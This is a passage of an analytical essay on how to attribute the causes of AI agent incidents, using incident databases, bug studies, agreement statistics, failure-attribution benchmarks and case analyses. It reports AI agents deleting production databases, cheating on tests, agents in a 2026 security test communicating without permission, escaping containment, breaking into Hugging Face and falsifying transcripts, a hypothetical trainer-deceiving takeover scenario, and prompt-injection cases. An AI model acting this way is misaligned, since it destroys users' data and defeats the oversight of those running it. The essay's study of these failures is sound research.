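Those categories describe what went wrong between a person and an agent, such as a user having no way to stop it. They are useful for designing controls, but they don't distinguish a model that keeps running after it receives a stop command from a harness that never delivers the command. Wang and colleagues also wanted to compare approval requirements and the range of actions each agent could take, but couldn't because incident reports rarely documented these consistently. So two teams working separately, one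 at Carnegie Mellon and the other on AIR, found much the same information missing.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has a smaller list but had better access to the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it could read the transcripts. Another 24 come from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three are from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

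METR's criterion also largely determines the origin of the failures it lists. It covers agents that knowingly exceed what their users wanted, which is usually a case of flawed learned generalisation, and excludes an agent that deletes a file because of a bug in its harness. METR's evaluators identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests, and the 18 listed cases are the ones they found most interesting. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

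Bug trackers show nearly the opposite mix. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines a random sample of 385 resolved bug reports and accepted code changes, drawn from 13,602 across 40 popular open-source agent projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28 percent) and changes in other software that a project relied on (21.9 percent). Even the faults the paper groups under "agent reasoning and control" are often ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong file path or a wrong token count.

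The way the researchers chose reports explains much of this. They left out user mistakes, which would include many flawed instructions, and problems that developers couldn't reproduce. A model failure that occurs once in fifty runs can easily look irreproducible. Most of the remaining problems were ones a programmer can fix by changing code. Most of the 145 developers they asked said the resulting categories covered the faults they had seen, but some wanted to add failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

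For the cases they do cover, bug trackers have an advantage over the press because an accepted code change shows what was repaired and who repaired it, and often comes with a software test. This is close to the evidence that the counterfactual test requires. But most of these faults caused crashes or failed installations rather than serious harm, and the project itself almost always made the repair.

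| Collection | How cases get in | Origin it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| AIID and AIAAIC | Public reports, mostly from the press | Flawed learned generalisation, among agent accidents |
| AIR | Security disclosures, databases and press | Adversarial compromise |
| METR's list | Agents acting against a user's intention | Flawed learned generalisation |
| Shah and colleagues | Resolved bugs and accepted code changes | Software fault |

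The entries in the last column are my inferences, since none of these collections uses the four origins. I based the entry for the press on what is newsworthy. Atherton and McGregor expect spectacular events and prominent companies to be overrepresented, and an agent that wipes a database and then writes a confession is more newsworthy than a request that went to the wrong server. None of the collections seems to favour flawed specifications. People who give an agent a careless instruction have little reason to publicise it, and maintainers close such reports in bug trackers as user error.

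The selection of records in AIR can make autonomous agents look far more dangerous than simple assistants. Among its records of generative systems that acted, 54 percent of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 percent of those with simple assistants. But most of the assistant records are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the figures became 45 percent and 42 percent. A single security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records in the original comparison, and none of those 75 involved real harm.

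The same thing could happen to a test of the prediction rule. Suppose the rule correctly identified the preventer in 80 percent of software faults and 20 percent of cases of flawed learned generalisation. In a collection with nine software faults for every case of flawed generalisation, the rule would be right 74 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would be right 26 percent of the time. A test should report results for each origin separately, because the overall score would mainly reflect the mix of origins in the collection.

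### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues sort the missing evidence into three groups: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Most of the items they list would answer a question that earlier cases left open.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user's messages | Whether the specification was flawed, as it may have been for Kiro |
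| Everything the harness sent to the model | Whether the harness lost an instruction, as Yue suspected |
| Web pages, emails and other outside content | Whether someone had planted an instruction |
| Exact model version, settings and change history | Whether the failure recurs, and whether a different model avoids it |
| Tools, permissions, errors and the state of each service | Which safeguards existed and whether they worked |

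Because some of this is too private to publish, Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, while developers and deployers keep complete ones for investigators who ask. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. An investigator who started two months after an incident might find nothing to examine. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to see the model's written reasoning, though they caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

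These records would make it much easier to identify a failure's origin and the safeguards in place, but they wouldn't show what each party would have had to spend on a remedy. An investigator would have to ask the companies, preferably soon after the incident, before a published fix makes the remedy look more obvious than it was.

Mandatory reporting could eventually supply some of the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template includes the questions "What went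 wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause for a final report.

It makes sense to ask little at first, because a developer may not yet know the cause. A week after its sycophantic update, OpenAI still had only a hypothesis about the cause. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. For example, Amazon could have answered both questions about Kiro with "user error". The OECD's proposed reporting framework asks for more detail, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error played a part. It also lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

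Better questions would help only with incidents that companies have to report. Lemkin had his database back within about a day, and Yue lost some email that she could probably restore. Neither case looks serious enough to require a report under the Act.

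## Can the causes be told apart afterwards?

Better records will settle a failure's origin only if people who read the same facts agree on it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and the first author of the paper about the shield-collecting agent, once tested this by asking his colleagues to classify two failures as outer or inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the training objective is wrong; in inner misalignment, the trained system pursues a different goal from the training objective.

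### A quiz for alignment researchers

In the shorter scenario, a company trains an AI system to write changes to a program. The system earns a reward each time programmers merge a change. They merge the useful changes and never misjudge one during training. Once deployed, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements.

The longer scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training, and that it wrote useful changes to trick the programmers while already planning to take over the world.

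More than ten full-time alignment researchers took the quiz. A majority called the shorter scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the longer one inner misalignment. Those answers are inconsistent, because the longer scenario is the shorter one with more information. If the extra detail makes the failure clearly inner, the shorter version should have been called inner or ambiguous. The researchers changed their minds quickly after discussing it, so the quiz is better evidence against quick labels than against careful ones.

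Shah considered three ways to draw the line, and each one depends on a further choice.

- **Compare objectives.** A failure is outer if the training objective differs from what the designers wanted, and inner if the system's behaviour departs from the training objective. But the training objective could be "how useful a programmer judges the change to be", which the human farms violate, or "how likely a programmer is to merge it", which they satisfy perfectly. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received. To choose between them, someone has to decide what reward the designers would have given in a situation that never came up.
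- **Check the feedback.** A failure is outer if the feedback in training was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalised badly. Both scenarios are then inner, provided that good feedback means rewarding useful changes. If it means rewarding useful changes made for the right reasons, the programmers gave the scheming system bad feedback throughout, and the longer scenario becomes outer. Real training also contains some mistaken rewards, so someone has to decide how many are enough to make a failure outer.
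- **Find the root cause.** This allows for a mixture of bad rewards and bad generalisation by asking which mattered most. It works only if one of them did, and often neither can claim that.

Shah concluded that the two terms are useful for planning how to build a safe system and misleading as labels for failures.

Some researchers defended the distinction in their replies. One argued that it is clear whenever rewards depend only on a system's outward behaviour. The test is whether the system was ever rewarded in training for doing something its programmers didn't want. That doesn't happen in either scenario, so both failures are inner. This test is usable, and Shah agreed that it was well defined, but he expected most real failures to involve both bad feedback and bad generalisation. Another reply gave a stronger objection than Shah's to comparing objectives. A reward that nobody gave cannot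 have influenced the trained system, so it makes little sense to classify the system's failures by it.

A separate comment on the dispute treats the line as a division of labour. The people who build a system with a narrow job have to decide what the reward must rule out and what the training process should get right without explicit instruction. I find this the most practical answer, but the label would then depend on how people had already divided the responsibility, which is awkward for anyone hoping to learn from it who was responsible.

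The careful clerk test used here also relies on a choice, because the investigator has to decide what a sensible person would take an instruction to mean. This hardly matters when the instruction covers the harmful act, as Lemkin's freeze did, but it matters much more when the instruction doesn't mention it. Suppose someone tells an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of a photo archive. One investigator could say that any careful clerk would have asked first, and another that the instruction allowed the deletion.

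### How to measure agreement

Two people who label the same cases will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a set of figures that we can apply to origins. Suppose two investigators each decide whether 100 failures were software faults:

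| | B: software fault | B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| A: software fault | 5 | 5 |
| A: something else | 5 | 85 |

The investigators agree on 90 of the 100 cases. But each chose "something else" 90 times, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases, and both choose "software fault" in another 1 percent. That makes expected agreement 82 percent and kappa (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They agree on most cases mainly because software faults are rare. If the four cells held 45, 5, 5 and 45, they would still agree on 90 cases, but kappa would be 0.80.

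Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and works with any number of people. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on results of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from results between 0.667 and 0.80.

### What people agree about

In Wang and colleagues' study of 695 incidents at Carnegie Mellon, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure types. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts read complete records of 220 failed runs and identified the component responsible for each failure and the step where it became inevitable.

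| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | How autonomously the agent was working | κ = 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | Which types of failure occurred | κ = 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which component was responsible | α = 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which step was decisive | α = 0.64 |

Annotators agree less about responsibility, although the studies differ too much for a strict comparison. By Krippendorff's standard, agreement on which component was responsible is high enough to support tentative conclusions, but agreement on which step was responsible falls just short.

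The agreement figures from Carnegie Mellon are high partly because Wang and colleagues based each type on observable evidence in the reports and avoided inferring intentions or mental states. The two coders had also written the definitions and revised them over more than sixteen rounds, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

None of this shows that people can agree on a failure's origin. Two coders could agree that Yue's messages didn't stop OpenClaw and still only be guessing whether the model received them.

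Coders could also agree because they had all read the same mistake. If they all relied on the disputed claim that Kiro "bypassed" an approval, they would get a high kappa whether or not the claim was true.

None of these studies measured agreement on the four origins. A fair test would give independent investigators the same full records, the same definitions and the option of answering "inconclusive". Without that option, investigators who were unsure would have to guess, and a shared habit of blaming the model could look like agreement.

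### Finding the decisive step

Researchers have worked more on the narrower task of finding the step at which a run went wrong. Most of this work is on multi-agent systems, in which several agents built on language models divide a job and pass messages to each other. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 labelled failures from 127 such systems.

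Its target is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition assumes that later actions adjust correctly after the correction. Canale and Soulis instead let the same agent continue, so it can make new mistakes.

Three experts read the logs to find the decisive steps, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and discussed those until they all agreed. The final labels are therefore the experts' shared judgment of what a repair would have done, which they did not test by making any repairs.

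In 2025, language models were poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-built system, the best result for the step was under 9 percent.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52 percent of the short transcripts, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long transcripts, which average 29 steps, finding the step in 39 percent. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of the long transcripts. The percentages imply that the test included only 28 long transcripts, so one transcript moves a score by almost four points.

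Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the step. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right in 48 percent of the short transcripts, compared with 14 percent for the best prompt. But the probe was trained on the experts' labels, so it may have learned some of their labeling habits as well as the causes.

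The judge's accuracy also depends on the records it has. With complete records, the standard method that Chen and colleagues tested found the responsible component in 66 percent of cases and the step in 30 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps increased its accuracy in finding the step only from 30 to 33 percent. But the method could test only the steps it already suspected, and a rerun that correctly contradicted the experts' label would have counted as an error.

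#### Rules that pick different steps

Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it at step 6. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 4 because it comes first, while Chen and colleagues would choose step 6 because the system could still recover until the checker failed. Both teams could apply their rules perfectly and still disagree about every case like this, because they are answering different questions, much as Shah's colleagues were.

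*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) allows a failure to have several contributing steps instead of looking for a single one. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and one marked 56.1 percent. This implies that when one expert marked a step, a given other expert had also marked it only about 48 percent of the time.

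Some of this disagreement is about what the agents should have done. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Both read the log correctly but judge it against different plans. An expert who marks steps liberally will also mark many that no other expert marks, even when they agree about the main problem.

In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look bad at this task by accepting only one answer. They had each model judge a log three times, ranked the steps by how often it chose them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts', with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random choices. Accepting only one answer probably explains some of the earlier low scores, but it can't explain all of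 them, because newer models also score much higher on Who&When, which still accepts only one.

This supports recording more than one origin for an incident. It also supports writing down what the agent should have done instead, since two investigators may disagree about that without noticing.

### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to labels assigned by reading a run's history. In November 2026 they supported this objection with research in which agents often failed to check their work properly even in runs that succeeded. They want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to freeze the run partway through, change only the part they blame, and let the same agent continue.

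Few studies restore a working state partway through a run and then continue the same agent. For a small survey, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that did this, and the other found three. The models also disagreed on the simpler question of how many papers changed an agent's history or surroundings during a run at all, counting 22 and 13.

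A company with access to the full system can sometimes come close to telling the causes apart, as xAI did when it removed lines from Grok's prompt. For most incidents, three things make this difficult.

#### Randomness

A model can respond differently to the same text, so one clean rerun proves very little. If a failure happens in one run out of 50, an investigator who repairs a suspected cause needs 149 clean reruns in a row before the probability of getting that result with an ineffective repair drops below 5 percent. These reruns are expensive when the agent works for hours on each one.

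An agent's environment can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies restored from each state always behaved the same as one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that position, every copy matched the original.

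An investigator who checked only whether the copies agreed with each other would have missed the error. In this experiment, the error did not affect the final results, which were the same in all 24 states. Nobody has measured how much such mismatches change the behaviour of a real model. A real model might respond to one unexpected tool failure by trying a different approach.

#### Changed models

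Companies replace and retire models, and rerunning a failed task on a successor tests a different system. Even the same model may not behave as it did when the task failed. An outsider who reran a failed task after Anthropic had fixed its 2025 bugs would have found the model working normally and could easily have concluded that the user had made a mistake.

#### Missing state

An agent's actions depend on more than its conversation. To rerun the PocketOS deletion, an investigator would also need Railway's interface as it worked before the company began delaying deletions. Railway was right to change it quickly, but such a repair prevents a faithful rerun unless someone keeps the old version.

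Editing the transcript also doesn't undo the damage. If an investigator removes a mistaken command from the transcript but the database is still empty, the agent faces a situation that could never have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting from a point before the mistake, or repairing both the transcript and the environment.

### What a full investigation found after the Uber crash

Ezell and colleagues cite the example of aviation and healthcare, where formal investigations reveal root causes and recurring patterns. The investigation of the first fatal crash between a self-driving car and a pedestrian shows what this approach can achieve when software makes the decisions.

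On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and a video of the operator, and published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally registered an emergency, it delayed hard braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while Uber's software was driving, and the operator was looking at her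 phone.

The NTSB has to state a probable cause, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against their growing complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds in detail and still didn't attribute the crash to one cause alone, which fits Macrae's count of 24 sources of risk.

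By the definitions used here, the probable cause was a failed safeguard, not an origin, because the operator was there to catch the software's mistakes. The design that did not account for people away from crosswalks comes closest to a flawed specification, because code that followed it faithfully would still have misjudged Herzberg. The braking delay worked as intended, so it was not a software fault. A classifier that had learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle might also have saved her, which would make flawed learned generalisation another origin.

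Volvo ran simulations of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in most of them and hit her at a much lower speed in the rest. These simulations are the closest thing in the case to rerunning the crash with one change, and the change they tested was a safeguard. Investigators could establish that the braking system would probably have saved her if it had been on, even without knowing why the self-driving software had failed.

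### Failures between agents

The four origins describe what can go wrong with one agent. To see whether they also cover failures between agents, suppose the online shop now runs two. The owner has told one to move completed orders into an archive and the other to delete customers who have no orders in the main table. Together they delete every customer whose orders are all complete.

Both models followed sensible instructions, the code worked and nobody attacked the shop. This still counts as a flawed specification, because any model that followed the instructions faithfully would have caused the same loss, and rewriting either instruction would have prevented it. The label fits well if one owner wrote both instructions, but if two companies each wrote one without knowing about the other, neither could have seen a mistake in its own. The category covers the case only because the phrase "allowed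 the harmful act" is very broad.

Another invented case fits none of the four categories. An employee at a supplier types the wrong product code, the supplier's agent reports that product as discontinued, and the shop's agent removes it from sale. The shop's instruction was adequate, a well-trained model would reasonably have accepted the supplier's report, and the code worked correctly. Nobody planted the error, so there was no adversarial compromise. A complete scheme would need a fifth category for wrong information supplied in good faith. No case classified so far belongs in it, but such errors will probably matter more as agents exchange more information across companies.

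Agents can also fail because of errors left by earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each started with a clean copy of the program, but 36.5 percent when they started with the results of earlier repairs. Anyone who examined only the later agent would have blamed it for many failures that began with those repairs.

#### The Hugging Face incident

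A real case from July 2026 involved far more agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its internal security tests found ways to communicate without permission, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the main events and estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

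OpenAI names four patterns that contributed, and two of them arose between agents:

| Pattern | Origin it suggests |
|---|---|
| Cheating to get a higher score | Flawed specification, if training rewarded it; flawed learned generalisation |
| Persisting with tasks that seemed impossible | Flawed specification; flawed learned generalisation |
| Communicating without permission | Flawed learned generalisation |
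| Adopting goals from other agents | Flawed learned generalisation |

The origins in the table are my reading of OpenAI's account. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some complex cheating, and believes that the unauthorised communication came from training that allowed agents to work together. The agents also exploited weaknesses in shared software, so I count software faults as another origin.

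Adopting another agent's goal resembles prompt injection, since the agent follows text that it should have treated as information. Whether it counts as adversarial compromise depends on whether an agent can be the "someone" who deliberately supplied the text. If an agent can't be, flawed learned generalisation still covers the case. The existing categories can therefore cover everything that happened, but they don't describe how the agents' contributions combined. Repairing one agent would have left more than a thousand others at work. A useful repair had to change the model many of them shared or close the channel between them.

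The two investigations differ somewhat about the agents' aims. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Both explanations could be true, because agents that wanted a high score could have pursued both aims, but they would suggest different changes to the test.

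The record was also less reliable than usual. Agents had researched how to disguise their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its three investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

A month before these reports appeared, METR had set out what outside investigators should ask after such an incident and what access they might need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation. OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than outsiders had for any other case here. But their work didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, and they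 didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI has since quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which is a sensible precaution but means that nobody can rerun it without the company's help. The investigators could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but the explanation of how the model learned to do it still depends on OpenAI's account.

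## Does the origin predict who could have prevented the harm?

Explaining a failure as thoroughly as OpenAI tried to explain the Hugging Face incident is worthwhile if the explanation shows who could have prevented the harm. Nine incidents have enough evidence for a first look at whether such explanations do.

### The nine cases together

| Case | Supported origin | Party the rule names | Who made the main fix | Cheapest preventer | Prediction |
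|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Flawed learned generalisation (probable) | Anthropic | Replit | Replit | Miss |
| Kiro | Flawed learned generalisation (tentative); flawed specification possible | Developer of Kiro's model | AWS | Group governing production access at AWS | Probable miss |
| PocketOS | Flawed learned generalisation (probable) | Anthropic | Railway | Railway | Miss |
| OpenClaw | Inconclusive | OpenClaw, Yue or the model developer | OpenClaw | OpenClaw (probable) | Undecided |
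| Grok | Software fault and flawed specification (both probable) | xAI | xAI | xAI | Probable hit |
| Claude, 2025 | Software fault | Anthropic; also the compiler's developers for one bug | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hit for two bugs, partial hit for one |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Software fault and flawed specification | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hit |
| EchoLeak (no documented harm) | Adversarial compromise and flawed learned generalisation; software fault (probable) | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Partial hit |
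| Cline | Adversarial compromise and flawed learned generalisation | Cline and Anthropic | Cline | Cline (probable) | Partial hit |

In every row, the company that made the main fix is also the party best placed to prevent the harm. This match is a reason for suspicion, because fixes are easier to see than remedies nobody tried. Anthropic may also have trained a later model to check before deleting without announcing it. The two columns rest on different evidence, though. Who was best placed depends on what each party could have known beforehand, how little work its remedy needed and how many people that remedy would have protected. For example, OpenClaw fixed its list of stop phrases, but it was probably best placed to prevent the harm because it could have required approval before bulk deletions.

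The rule would still have been wrong to name Anthropic even if Lemkin had been better placed than Replit to prevent the harm, or PocketOS better placed than Railway. It would have been right only if retraining a model had been easier than separating two databases or extending a delay that Railway already had.

### Scoring the rule

To count the results, we have to decide how to treat partial hits and OpenClaw, whose origin is unknown. We can count both against the rule, and then count both in its favour. The Claude episode of 2025 counts as a partial hit because we got two names for one of its three bugs.

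| Scoring | Successes | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only full hits count, and OpenClaw is a miss | 2 of 9 (22 percent) | 3 to 60 percent |
| Partial hits count, and OpenClaw is a hit | 6 of 9 (67 percent) | 30 to 93 percent |

Each interval contains the success rates that would be compatible with the result if the nine cases were a random sample. Together, the intervals cover almost all rates from 3 to 93 percent.

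Less likely readings of the evidence widen the range of scores further. If hidden software faults explain Replit and PocketOS, a careless instruction explains Kiro, and Amazon counts as a single party, the generous score rises to nine out of nine. If instead the training of Grok and Claude contributed to their failures, and we count teams separately, the rule gives an extra team in both cases and the strict score falls to zero.

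The cases aren't a random sample either. They were chosen because they are well documented, usually by the company that fixed the problem, and because together they cover all four origins. The score depends on this selection. In bug trackers, the project that owns the faulty code almost always repairs it, so nine typical bug reports would probably all be hits. Adding them would raise the strict score from 2 of 9 to 11 of 18, or 61 percent, but we would learn nothing new about agents that delete databases.

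All three misses are cases of flawed learned generalisation, where the rule points to the company that trained the model. In all the full hits, one company trained the model, built the product and ran it, so almost any rule would have pointed to the right company.

### Two simpler rules

The comparison is fairer without Kiro, Grok and the two Claude episodes, because one company held most of the roles in each. For the other five cases, we can compare the origin rule with two alternatives. The first is to always pick the agent maker, and the second is to pick whoever controlled the permission the agent used or the step that couldn't be undone.

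| Case | Origin | Agent maker | Permission or irreversible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| PocketOS | Miss | Miss (Cursor) | Partial hit (PocketOS and Railway) |
| OpenClaw | Undecided | Hit | Miss (Yue, who connected the mailbox) |
| EchoLeak | Partial hit | Hit | Partial hit (Microsoft, and customers who set file access) |
| Cline | Partial hit | Miss (Anthropic) | Hit |
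| Full hits | 0, or 1 if OpenClaw's was a software fault | 3 | 2 |

Five cases are too few to show which rule is best. But the agent maker rule does at least as well as the origin rule in these cases, and anyone can apply it on the day of the incident without reading a log. It gives the wrong answer when a hosting company or the deployer had the easy remedy, as in the PocketOS and Cline cases.

The permission rule has an unfair advantage. Many of the judgments about easy prevention were based on permissions, delays and backups, so the rule will tend to match them. It is still useful as advice about where to look first, but it doesn't help in the case where Claude gave worse answers. No permission was too broad in that case and nothing irreversible happened, and Anthropic's engineers had to find the faulty route, setting or line of code.

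### What knowing the origin is good for

Knowing the origin of a failure adds little to working out who could have stopped a particular harm, because a safeguard works whatever the origin. It helps much more in working out who can stop a whole class of failures. Railway's delay protects against one way of losing data on one company's service, whereas only the model developer can change what a model has learned. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly states that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about how people will use it, while companies further down the chain know the use but have less opportunity to change the behaviour.

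This will probably matter more over time, because whoever builds a safeguard has to anticipate what an agent might do, and a more capable agent can do more things. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to be contained, but they reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. An agent that strongly prioritizes finishing its task might get around a blocked deletion by overwriting the records instead.

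The invented shops give a sense of how far safeguards would have to weaken. With 100,000 shops, the delayed deletion cost about $100 per shop and saved the records nine times out of ten. Retraining left a total of $2,030 in expected losses and costs. If the delay saves a share *s* of the records, its total is

$4,000 × (1 − *s*) + $100,

which reaches $2,030 when *s* is about 52 percent. So if agents learned to get around the delay in nearly half of cases, and retraining still halved the losses, the model developer would become the cheapest preventer. On those figures, a safeguard can get a good deal worse before naming its owner becomes a mistake.

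This argument justifies recording the origin of each failure and gives model developers a reason to study failures that somebody else has already fixed. But it doesn't make the prediction rule work for the nine cases. Nobody showed in any of them that better training was available in time, whereas Replit and Railway each changed their systems within days. The argument also depends on developers being able to tell whether retraining worked. If a more capable model can get around a safeguard, it may also behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

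### Did the fixes look cheap beforehand?

Every judgment that a remedy would have been easy is subject to hindsight bias, because we make it after learning what went wrong. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured how hindsight bias affects judgments of fault. Participants considered whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Of those who read the evidence as if at a hearing before any flood, 24 percent thought the precaution was justified. Of those who read matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions meant to counter the bias made no significant difference.

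The same thing could easily happen with agents. Extending a delay to one more route looks trivial once we know which route mattered. Suppose Railway's engineers had a list of 50 gaps that all looked equally worrying, and closing each took 80 hours (both figures are invented). They would have needed 4,000 hours to be sure of closing the gap that mattered, because they couldn't have known in advance which one it was.

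Evidence from before the incident is the best protection against this bias, and several cases have such evidence. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost data through the same request, and a Railway employee explained why. That made this gap stand out from the others on the list. Replit's users were discussing its shared database six months before the incident. Cline had a report describing the weakness in its project. Willison had already seen leaks like EchoLeak in a dozen products.

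The judgment is weaker for OpenClaw. Its developers knew that compaction discards old conversation, but there is no sign that anyone had warned them this could lead an agent to empty an inbox. The judgment is weakest for Kiro, because Amazon has published nothing about what it knew of its engineers' permissions before December 2025. A cautious reader could drop both cases, but the scores would hardly change. The strict score would be 2 of 7 and the generous score 5 of 7.

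### When one preventer isn't enough

Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that Calabresi's idea of looking for the cheapest preventer assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the harm. If either party can prevent an accident entirely by taking one step, only the party whose step costs less should take it. In most real situations, both parties can reduce the risk but neither can eliminate it.

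In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), an accident would cause a loss of 100, and its probability depends on whether the injurer and the victim take care.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
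| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

If we could name only one preventer, we would name the injurer, whose care costs 0.60 per unit of expected loss avoided, compared with 0.67 for the victim's. But relying on the injurer alone would waste money. Once the injurer takes care, the victim's care avoids a further expected loss of 4 at a cost of 2, so its cost per unit falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

Precautions can also overlap, as retraining and the delayed deletion did in the invented shops. The PocketOS incident looks more like this, because either moving the token or delaying the deletion would have been almost enough on its own. Naming one party therefore makes sense for that incident. It makes less sense for data destruction by agents in general, because no single remedy covers all the ways it can happen.

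Liability rules affect which of these precautions people take. In Shavell's example, only the victims take care when there is no liability, and the total is 14. Under strict liability, injurers must always pay, so victims who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful, and the total is 13. If injurers pay only when they were negligent, and courts set the right standard, both sides take care and the total falls to 11.

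That last condition is hard to meet for AI. Shavell notes that a negligence rule encourages only the kinds of care that a court can observe and assess. A court can establish how fast a driver was going but not how often they checked the mirror. Similarly, a court could establish whether Cursor's agent asked for confirmation but would struggle to judge whether Anthropic had chosen its training data well. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to take both kinds of care.

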